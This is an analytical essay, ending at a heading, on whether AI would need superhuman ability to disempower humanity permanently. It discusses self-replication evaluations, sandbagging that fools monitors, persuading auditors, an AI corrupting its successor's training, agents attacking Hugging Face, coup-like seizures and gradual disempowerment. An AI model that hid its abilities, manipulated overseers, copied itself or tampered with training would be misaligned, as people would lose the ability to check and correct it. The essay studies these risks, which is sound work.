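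Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra thinks the number matters for predicting takeovers, because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might get by with those it could coerce or who took its side.

A smaller workforce is easier for an AI to control. If an AI depended on 10 million people and one in a thousand resisted, it would face 10,000 saboteurs in mines, factories and power stations, compared with one if it depended on a thousand people. But each worker in the smaller group would be harder to replace, unless the AI could talk a newcomer through the job.

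People may not know that they are working for an AI. An electrician can maintain a substation without knowing which data centre it supplies, and an AI that owned ordinary companies could pay wages. The AI can rely on these workers while its control is secret or people tolerate it. Once people want to end that control, they can strike, cut cables or stop delivering fuel.

An AI that ruled through human workers would need fewer robots and less tacit knowledge than one that replaced them, but it would have a greater need to control people. It would have to keep that control until robots could replace its workers, which might take a decade or more. If the chance of a successful revolt were 5% each year, a number invented for illustration, the AI would have about a 60% chance of lasting 10 years and a 36% chance of lasting 20. Ruling this way could be enough for a takeover, but it is less clearly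 enough for a permanent one, because the workers would keep some power to undo it.

### Copying itself

An AI that can copy itself to new computers is harder to shut down, because people have to find and disable every copy. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of the skills this takes, such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

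The models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at setting themselves up on the new computers and staying there. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate itself. But because AISI tested each skill separately, passing every task doesn't show that a model can combine the skills.

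*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that newer models can complete the whole process without human help on deliberately weak test machines. This makes the 2025 results less reassuring, though real networks have defenders.

Both sets of tests measured ability rather than inclination. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

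Ten thousand copies of an AI in ten countries would be hard to remove, because shutting down one machine would leave the others running. But the copies would still depend on people to run the power stations and make the chips, and making more copies would not change that.

An AI could also avoid resistance by hiding what it can do. AISI looked for "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when researchers told them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without such instructions, but it could have missed cases because its detection methods became less accurate on harder tasks.

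### Talking people round

An AI that has to overcome resistance, or keep a human workforce, would benefit from being very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

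AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested. Its advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary people, 5.6 over the winners of a persuasion tournament and 4.6 over elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human.

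Some of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, so it could make about three times as many factual claims per conversation as it could with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

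In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

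Changing someone's mind a little about a policy is very different from getting them to betray their employer or accept a new ruler. The participants had volunteered to chat, their persuaders were strangers, and nobody stood to lose more than a pound. People who knew that an AI was trying to seize power would probably be more suspicious. But an AI can talk to millions of people repeatedly, and nobody knows whether that would make the effect last. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors. The effect might need to last only until they approved the AI.

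### How far current systems are from this

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the kinds of ability AI systems would need to cause a loss of control. They would have to hide their behaviour from oversight, plan and act by themselves in complex environments, and evade attempts to regain control. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough, as Stix and colleagues also found. According to Computer Weekly, the report's central finding is that current systems can't yet cause such scenarios, and that there is too little evidence to say when or how they might.

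The International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's network attack and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, still describes current abilities as "insufficient to allow a loss of control", but it cites the February report for this, so it is not an independent assessment. It also says that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing, and that today's systems have used their limited abilities in certain scenarios.

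Permanent disempowerment is harder to cause than the loss of control these assessments consider, because the 2026 report's definition of loss of control includes cases in which people could regain control at enormous cost. If current systems can't cause even a recoverable loss of control, they can't remove human control for good.

The abilities the report lists mostly concern avoiding human resistance. Less work has gone into measuring how much AI still depends on people. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, from mines to power plants, and work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Repeating the count every year would show how fast that dependence is shrinking.

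## Whether permanent disempowerment requires broadly superhuman AI

To end human control permanently, an AI would have to get past people's defences and then manage without their willing help. Many people conclude that only a broadly superhuman AI, one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could do this. If they are right, permanent disempowerment requires far more capability than mass death or a long blackout, and people will keep control of their future as long as nobody builds such an AI.

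The argument has three premises:

1. People can detect an attempt to take control, resist it, and recover if they lose ground.
2. Permanent disempowerment happens only if something gets past these defences and keeps getting past them.
3. Only an AI that is better than humans at nearly everything could do that.

The premise about permanence is nearly true by definition. The other two are much easier to dispute, partly because they assume a single AI opposing all of humanity.

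Definitions of loss of control don't settle whether it requires broadly superhuman AI. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers place loss of control at the point where AI systems become more intelligent than humans, while others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". His wording is hard to dispute because any machine that took control would have been sufficiently capable, but it leaves the threshold open. The definitions that mention superintelligence show where their writers expect the danger to be, but they are not evidence that a weaker system would fail to take control.

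### Enough, or necessary?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, focuses its warnings on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines this as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods.

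This means that superintelligence would be enough for a takeover, though something less might be too. MIRI concentrates on superintelligence because it expects AI to pass through the human level quickly. In Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an AI could help to redesign itself. If MIRI is right, AI would spend only a short time at the levels where a weaker AI might be able to take over, so whether it could would matter little in practice. It would matter much more if AI stayed near human level for years.

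titotal arrives at a demanding requirement from the opposite direction. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal argues that a dangerous AI has to hit two targets, wanting to dominate humanity and being able to, and that almost all human-level AIs will miss the second. All complex software has bugs, and all people have mental flaws. Developers will remove the flaws that make an AI worse at its job, but nobody's job is to conquer the planet, so flaws that matter only for conquest will tend to remain. Many steps in a takeover plan also can't be worked out by thinking alone. For example, no amount of intelligence can reliably guess a stranger's password at the first attempt from a chat log. An AI that has to experiment takes longer, makes mistakes and gives people more chances to notice.

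A commenter on the post argues that to conquer the world, an agent would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering, running large organisations and more. The commenter thinks this is extremely unlikely because specialists usually beat generalists. Similarly, titotal argues that a triathlete would lose to a relay team made up of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner.

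There are two good replies. One is that general-purpose models tend to improve at many things at once, as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and companies want AIs that can run a large business, which takes many of the skills that a takeover would. The other is that the relay comparison counts against the requirement. The winning team has no all-rounder, and a group of cooperating specialist AIs could likewise have every skill needed without any of them being superhuman at nearly everything.

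Another reader objects that titotal argues against particular disasters without describing how humanity survives in the long run. The objection is fair, because later AIs could succeed even if early ones would fail. titotal replies that the difficulty of a takeover might rise faster than AI's ability as people learn from failed attempts.

### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs no cleverer than people could win by weight of numbers. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do when working remotely. Training such an AI would take far more computing than running it, so its developer would already own or rent enough computers to run a huge number of copies. The number that could run for a year is

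N = T / (r × 3.15 × 10⁷)

where T is the number of operations needed to train the AI, r is the number per second needed to run one copy, and 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky assumed that T was 10³⁰ and r was 10¹⁴, for an AI developed around 2036. This gives about 320 million copies, or roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

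Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Karnofsky's figure for T is about 2,000 times larger. Grok 4 is not the AI he imagines, and newer models may have taken more computing, but the estimate shows what would follow if a human-level AI could be trained on a similar scale.

| Operations to train (T) | Operations per second per copy (r) | Copies that could run for a year |
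|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.6 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 16,000 |

The answers differ by a factor of 20,000. Nobody knows the right value of r, and the value Karnofsky chose was already a tenth of the central estimate in the report he took it from. If human-level AI arrives early because it needs less training, fewer copies can run at first, as long as each copy takes the same compute to run.

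The computers used to train the AI don't set a fixed limit on the number of copies, though. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, each of which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If all of these chips ran only Karnofsky's AI at full speed, there would be about 150 million copies at once. The number of copies therefore depends mostly on how many chips people give the AIs or fail to stop them from taking.

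A large population of AIs also has to act together. Copies of one model might cooperate easily. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on Hugging Face, although they had all been given the same kind of task. AIs from different developers might have competing goals, and some might side with people. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until companies have spread them through the economy. They then need servers that people can't shut down, perhaps rented by human allies. A commenter replies that almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have a strong reason to unite once they saw signs of one, though humanity's record of uniting against global problems is mixed.

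Karnofsky's argument works against the claim that any single AI must be superhuman. Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer that 100 million tireless experts, sharing everything they learn, would be superhuman as a group. But this makes the requirement much less useful as a warning sign, because evaluators usually test one model at a time and none of the copies would look superhuman.

### Narrow strengths and weak defences

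One of Sotala's crucial capabilities may be enough for an AI to kill millions, but taking permanent control requires several things to go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs independent successes in five areas, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy, weapons and logistics. An AI with a 50% chance in each area would succeed 3% of the time. Raising its chance in hacking alone to 99% would increase that to only 6%, while raising its chance in every area to 90% would increase it to 59%.

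This is the strongest argument that an AI would need broad ability, but the chances of success depend as much on the defences as on the AI. If people had automated their armies, factories and supply lines and protected them so badly that even a mediocre AI had a 90% chance in each of the other four areas, the brilliant hacker would succeed 65% of the time. An AI that took over a country's networked drones and automated warehouses would not need to invent weapons or have much skill at logistics.

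Defenders can use AI too. titotal imagines a future in which 1,000 equally powerful safe AIs confront each AI that goes rogue, so no rogue ever becomes capable of world domination, however powerful AI gets. On this view, an AI's ability to take over depends on its lead over everyone else, not on its absolute capability. The reply is that defenders have to protect everything at once, and that many organisations are slow to fix even well-known weaknesses. This defence would also fail if the safe AIs shared a hidden flaw.

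A narrow AI would find it harder to hold power than to seize it. Stolen drones would still need spare parts and charging, and people would have time to look for a way to take them back. So a narrow AI might seize control of a badly defended country, but to keep control permanently, it would have to gain broader abilities or find others that had them.

### Help from people

The picture of AI against humanity also leaves out the people who would help AI, some of whom might want power for themselves. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, asks whether a few people could use superhuman AI to seize a country or even the world. Forethought reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme concentration of power as the second most pressing problem in the world.

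Davidson's question is about superhuman AI, so it isn't evidence that weaker systems would be enough. But seizing a country has never required superhuman ability. Political scientists counted more than 450 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Plotters have usually needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and many coups failed because those people refused. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials about as well as they do would remove that obstacle.

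*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to do people's current jobs faster and more cheaply without letting one actor seize control of all the others. History gives this view some support, since coups are common and world conquest has never happened. A group that controlled one country would still face other governments with their own AIs and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

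It is also unclear whether rule by a few people counts as permanent human disempowerment. Nearly everyone would lose influence, but a small group of humans would still make the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki require working institutions for meaningful influence, and a dictator's personal power would not give humanity as a whole such institutions. Dictators also die and fall out with their allies, so the loss would be permanent only if something, such as AI enforcement, stopped people from recovering their influence.

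A misaligned AI might use such a group instead of working for it. It could offer a government weapons or intelligence in return for data centres and protection, and the government might not discover the AI's goals until it depended on the AI. With this help, the AI would need much less ability to escape and survive on its own. But allies who can withdraw their protection keep some control over the AI, just as its human workers would, so their help reduces the capability needed to seize power more than the capability needed to keep it.

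### Building a stronger successor

A modestly capable AI might not need to take over itself if it could control the development of a stronger one that would. It might escape, earn money, and set up its own AI laboratory, using a company with human staff as a front. Or it might stay where it was and secretly tamper with the training of its developer's next model so that the new model shared its goals.

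Building a stronger AI in secret would be difficult. Chips run at perhaps a third of their maximum speed during training, so repeating a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 170,000 H100s for 100 days. A secret project would have to hide the chips and the power station's worth of electricity they used. An AI inside an established developer would not have this problem, because the company would provide the chips and think the project was its own.

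The modest AI would also face its own alignment problem. If it were no better than people at giving an AI the intended goals, it might build a successor that ignored its wishes. Alignment might be easier if the successor was very similar to it, but a mistake would leave the modest AI as powerless as everyone else.

If the plan worked, the AI that finally took control might well be broadly superhuman, so the requirement would still literally hold. But people might have lost their last good chance to intervene much earlier, before any AI was that capable. Anyone who uses the requirement to decide when to start worrying should therefore ask how capable an AI has to be to corrupt the next one. That depends on how closely people check the training, and corrupting the next AI could be much easier than conquering the world.

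### Losing control without a fight

All these routes involve someone trying to take control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning) describes one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people's interests partly because people control them directly, through voting and consumer choice, and partly because the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI that replaces human labour and thinking weakens both kinds of influence.

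The process begins in the economy, with ordinary decisions about costs. A person might charge $50 to check a contract and make a mistake 5% of the time, while an AI charges $1 and makes a mistake 10% of the time. If a mistake costs $100, the expected cost is $55 with the person and $11 with the AI, so a company would choose the AI even though it makes twice as many mistakes. As companies make similar choices, people earn less of the economy's income, and businesses have less reason to serve them and more reason to serve governments and other businesses. Competition also pushes companies to hand over management decisions to AI, because human managers are slower.

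People could still have an income without jobs if they owned shares or if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money. Critics of the argument think AI advisers could help them invest. But someone who can earn a wage can start again after losing their savings, while someone whose work is worthless depends on the state to protect their property or pay them a benefit. The state's incentives therefore become much more important.

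Culture changes as AI produces more of what people read and watch, and perhaps becomes a friend or partner to many of them. Until now, people have passed on every idea, so ideas that badly harmed the groups that held them tended to die out. This protection weakens if AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves. Critics reply that people can choose what to watch, and that even if only 1% of AI-made content supported human interests, it might be about as engaging as the rest, because there is a limit to how engaging anything can be. Kulveit's side can answer that culture also shapes what people enjoy and believe, so audiences don't judge it independently.

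States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and carry out government work. Political scientists have often argued that governments funded by oil are less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers, and revenue from AI companies could have a similar effect. Officials might rely on AI to draft laws and decide cases until no person understood the system well enough to change it. If AI also ran the police and army, mass protests would be much less effective because there would be no soldiers who could refuse to fire on the protesters.

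Each of these changes can drive the others. Businesses that profit from AI can fund political campaigns and media that favour more AI, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that every decision along the way could be reasonable. People might still keep their formal authority but lose their real influence, like the British monarch, in whose name the government collects taxes that he doesn't set.

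A sceptic could reply that the connections between the economy, culture and the state might also protect people. All three start out fairly responsive to humans, so a healthy political system might correct the economy before the economy corrupted politics. Kulveit and colleagues need a reason to expect harm to spread between these systems faster than it is corrected, and their best one is competition. A company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake may lose ground to one that doesn't, and nobody wants to be the first to hold back.

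### How much ability gradual loss takes

Kulveit and colleagues largely assume that AI will become good enough to replace people, so their argument doesn't establish the minimum capability required. The contract example suggests that AI's work doesn't have to be superhuman, because cheap and adequate work can be enough. But AI would need to be able to do a broad range of work. If it replaced every lawyer and programmer but no electricians, soldiers or nurses, the workers who weren't replaced could still strike. People would lose most of their bargaining power only when AI and robots could do nearly all the work that institutions need, including physical work.

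The replacement doctrine is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Its holders think humans will keep participating in the economy, "if only as consumers", but Kulveit and colleagues think an economy that needs people only as consumers would already be well on the way to disempowering them.

The AI systems also don't have to seek power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* accepts that people could end up disempowered, or even extinct, after preventing AIs from scheming against them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the default result of developing superintelligence, even if every system does what its user and developer want, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. His argument assumes superintelligence, so it gives more support to the claim that obedient AI can be dangerous than to the claim that weaker AI can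 be.

Davidson is much less worried. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that gradual disempowerment is about 10 times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Because humans are often selfish and incompetent, he thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could go very well and even increase people's effective control. He also expects people to be able to respond to problems as they appear.

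Whether he is right depends largely on what "aligned" means. An AI that understood and protected people's long-term interests would warn them before they lost influence, and they could act on the warning. An AI that only did what a company or ministry asked might help it compete while the public lost influence, even if no single exchange went wrong. Developers seem more likely to build the second kind, at least at first. Davidson's comparison is still useful because a slow process leaves more time to respond than a coup does.

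*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even if only for military systems, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it before the worst effects occur. Without agreed measurements, people who disagree about whether AI is helping officials or replacing their judgement have no good way to settle the question.

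*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early data on individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the AI might leave users with a distorted view of reality, judgements that weren't their own, or actions that went against their values. The severe forms appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when users discussed relationships and personal life, and they became more frequent over time. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly, which gives a company that trains on ratings an incentive to make the problem worse.

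These results measure the potential for harm in conversations, not a loss of influence over society. The researchers distinguish this individual problem from the one Kulveit describes, which is more permanent and comes from the structure of institutions. They also think people will compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against autonomous AIs, so some people may gain influence for a while as others lose it.

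### Would the loss be permanent?

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that they leave out most of the reasons why it might not. He says their feedback loops only make matters worse, as though society would not react to its own decline. Major technological changes have often provoked organised resistance, such as the machine-breaking of English textile workers in 1811 and 1812 and the attacks on threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of such resistance in strikes and protests over AI, and notes that many of the workers now affected are skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

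He also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has stronger employment protection and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate, so the three are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. If even one large country kept its people in charge, humanity would keep some influence, and other countries could see an alternative.

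This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline. It is a weaker objection to permanence, because resistance prevents permanent disempowerment only if it succeeds. The English machine-breakers failed to stop mechanisation. Their descendants gained power later largely because factories and armies needed them, and AI could remove that need. Countries that keep people in charge might also come under pressure from richer or better-armed rivals. Jedlička himself describes how early choices can become hard to reverse.

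A simple model with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Let x be people's share of influence, starting at 1, and suppose they lose 5% of what they have each year. If politics also restores 4% of the lost influence every year, x settles where 0.05x = 0.04(1 − x), at about 44%. People end up much weaker but never lose everything. If instead their ability to win influence back shrinks along with the influence they still have, the yearly gain is 0.04x(1 − x). This is always smaller than the loss, so x falls towards zero. In this version people keep some influence only if the restoring rate is above the 5% loss rate. At a restoring rate of 10%, x settles at 50%.

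Kulveit's case for permanence therefore depends on AI weakening people's ability to correct their institutions almost everywhere. The forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that this ability may already be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume, which would let societies become dependent on AI faster and more deeply. If so, countries with healthy institutions have time that others lack. No current measure shows how close a society is to permanently losing the ability to change course.

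### Which premises survive

The premise that people can detect, resist and recover is strongest when a single AI attacks early, before people have given AIs much control. It is weak for gradual disempowerment, because there may be no attack to detect and many people will welcome each step. It is also weaker when governments or companies side with the AI, because people resisting it must then overcome other humans too.

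An AI would plausibly need to be broadly superhuman to take permanent control if it acted alone against a united world that still ran its own armies, factories and power stations. Each AI could need less ability if there were many of them, if automated systems were badly protected, or if people helped them. An earlier, weaker AI could also decide the outcome by controlling the next model, even if a superhuman AI completed the takeover.

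Permanent disempowerment more plausibly requires broad AI capability than superhuman capability. Permanent control seems to require AI systems that can together do, or reliably direct, nearly all the work an economy depends on, including the physical work. An AI that excels only at biology or hacking falls far short of this. A large number of human-level systems with good robots might be enough, especially if people had already chosen to hand over most of that work. This would still take much more capability than killing 10 million people.

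## Whether a disaster that society survives can still fix a bad future

An AI able to kill 10 million people may be far from able to rule the world, but the survivors of its attack could still lose control of their future. A frightened government might hand emergency powers to one leader, or to one AI system, and never get them back. If this is a realistic danger, an AI capable only of causing the disaster could also bring about permanent disempowerment, and it would be misleading to say that this outcome takes a more capable system.

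The force of this objection depends on how often people recover from disasters and on what could stop them.

### Splitting the risk in two

Sienicki and Sienicki split the total risk of an existential catastrophe into a part that follows a disaster and a part that doesn't:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale disaster that AI helps to cause. E is extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three after the disaster. The last term covers cases of E without such a disaster, which might include gradual disempowerment.

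The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it is always true but gives no evidence about the size of any term. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in. If the chance of such a disaster this century were 10%, and 5% of these disasters led to a permanent loss, they would contribute 10% × 5% = 0.5% to the total. If people were worse at recovering and 30% led to a permanent loss, they would contribute 3%, which is six times as much.

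Some of those losses would have happened anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a disaster and a permanent loss can occur in the same future without one causing the other. To allow for this, the calculation includes an assumed 2% risk of permanent loss in a world without a disaster. The table compares the total risk with what it would be if no disaster could happen.

| Chance of permanent loss after a disaster | Contribution of disasters | Total risk | Change because of disasters |
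|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.9% | −0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | +0.3 points |
| 30% | 3% | 4.8% | +2.8 points |

In the top row, the disaster makes a permanent loss less likely, as it would if people learned enough from it to prevent something worse. The objection therefore holds only if disasters make a bad future more likely than it already was, and showing a chain of events that could go wrong is not enough to establish that.

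An average also hides differences between disasters. Suppose that 8 of the 10 percentage points are smaller disasters with a 1% chance of permanent loss, and the other 2 are enormous ones with a 21% chance. The total is still 0.5%, but the enormous disasters account for more than four fifths of it. We therefore can't infer much about what 10 million deaths would do from evidence that a billion deaths might end civilisation.

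### What people have recovered from

The historical record on population and technology is encouraging. A Happier World, a video series, summarises the case for recovery in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to slow its technology or economy. Ten million deaths today would be about 0.12% of humanity, some 80 times smaller than the share of the world's population killed by the Black Death.

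The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. A limited train service was running within days, and the city regained its population within a decade. Rome took much longer to recover after the Western Empire fell. Its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s.

Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and other cities grew while Rome shrank. No known disaster has killed more than 20% of the world's population, so nobody has seen how people would cope if no region could send help.

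Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, considered three hypothetical disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, with worse damage to infrastructure and climate each time. She asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation of each. She judged extinction exceedingly unlikely after the mildest, very unlikely after the second, and fairly unlikely after the worst, which would leave about 800,000 people alive.

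She first argues that food left in shops and warehouses would keep the survivors alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. This may be harder than it sounds. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food.

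The survivors would also live in many separate groups. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, and gives each group a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same 8 million lived in 80 groups of 100,000 with the same odds, that chance would be 45%, though she finds it implausible that such large groups would be so likely to die out.

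She acknowledges that this calculation assumes each group's fate is independent of the others'. If there were also a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. A disease that stayed in the environment might do that, and so might an AI that was still working and hostile. Her estimates are a better fit for a disaster that is over than for one with an attacker who can try again.

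Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She calls her work a first step and spent only 5 to 10 hours on some parts of it. Even so, her mildest case involves 400 times as many deaths as the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, which leaves a lot of room for error.

Surviving a disaster is easier than rebuilding an industrial society afterwards. MacAskill considers a disaster that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. The survivors would have machines to copy, libraries, and probably some engineers and chemists, so he expects them to industrialise again, though it might take centuries. His main worry is that people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach, and a small population would struggle to restart industry without it.

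### Recovering without the same values

Rodriguez deliberately leaves out whether survivors might end up in a dystopia they can't escape, or stop making technological progress. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for the academic collection *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks the risk of dystopia deserves more attention. In a comment on the video, he says that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they might be much worse for further progress than today's.

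Optimism about society's values after a disaster is more doubtful, and there is little evidence to settle the question. People who expect values to get worse point out that democracy is recent and that frightened societies tend to be less trusting. But some of the countries best placed to feed themselves after a nuclear winter, such as Australia and New Zealand, are democracies, and the four billion or more survivors would remember how they had lived before.

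For a disaster that kills about 10 million people, extinction and irreversible collapse probably account for very little of the risk of permanent loss. Covid-19 killed more people than that, and society did not collapse. So anyone who puts the chance of a permanent loss at 5%, let alone 30%, must be relying almost entirely on permanent disempowerment, in which people survive with their technology intact but lose control over their future.

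### A weakened society

This could happen through what Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn call global turbulence, in which change overwhelms existing institutions and makes it harder to cooperate or plan ahead. This idea underlies Sotala's worry that damage from one AI could make the next one harder to stop.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, imagines a world in which AI causes several kinds of harm at once, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of biological weapons. None of them need be fatal, but he worries that each makes society worse at dealing with the rest.

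He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality may lead to unrest and weaker governments. Responding to repeated attacks uses up money, officials' time and hospital beds, and people may become so tired of disasters that they stop trying. Rich people can protect themselves from much of the harm, so those with the most power have less reason to act. And if nobody knows which information to trust, a country may be unable to agree on what the problem is.

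Bales concludes from this that an AI takeover is more plausible in such a world, because the AI would not need to be as capable to succeed. It would also need less desire for power to make an attempt, since trying would be less risky. The effect could be large. In the earlier example of a takeover that needs independent successes in five areas, an AI with a 50% chance in each succeeds 3% of the time. If turmoil raised its chance in each area to 70%, it would succeed 17% of the time without becoming more capable.

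Disasters that society survives don't make a bad future permanent by themselves, because institutions can recover once the shocks stop. Something else would have to make it permanent while institutions are weak, such as an AI taking control. That AI doesn't need to be the one that caused the first disaster, but it must be able to keep control.

Bales gives some evidence for the individual steps. Covid-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks, and there is research on disaster fatigue and on how inequality contributes to political instability. He gives no example of the whole chain and says he is trying only to show that it is plausible enough to study. He also leaves out most of the ways harms could offset each other, because he is interested in cases where things go badly.

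### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments often take on extra powers in a crisis, and some keep them. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and didn't scrap them until 1952. The national emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was still in force more than 20 years later, because each president kept renewing it. In Germany, the decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933 lasted as long as the Nazi regime did.

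The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. At that rate, a country with a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year would have about a 7% chance in a year of emergency. This is probably the best evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the emergencies caused the declines. Leaders who already want more power are more likely to declare an emergency, and the crisis behind a declaration can harm a democracy too. A decline in democracy also usually stops far short of dictatorship.

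An AI disaster might be especially likely to give governments lasting powers, because the danger that justified them would remain. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a government that sets up mass surveillance to stop people from building or releasing dangerous AI. The surveillance may be necessary at first, but a government that can watch every laboratory and data centre can also watch its opponents. If the technology stays dangerous, there is never an obvious time to end the surveillance.

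Martin considers a stable worldwide totalitarian regime severe but not very plausible, because totalitarian states are rare. He thinks a modest drift towards authoritarian government is more likely, but doesn't count that as existential. He says he scored his scenarios on intuition, so the ranking is one informed person's guess.

Past emergency regimes have all been reversible in principle. The British dropped identity cards after public complaints and a critical court judgment. Egypt's state of emergency, in force since 1981, lapsed in 2012 after mass protests had brought down the president. Allied armies ended the Nazi regime. In each case somebody outside the government still had enough power to force a change or embarrass the people in charge. A government with AI police and soldiers might take away that power, which a disaster alone would not do.

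### Blame and war

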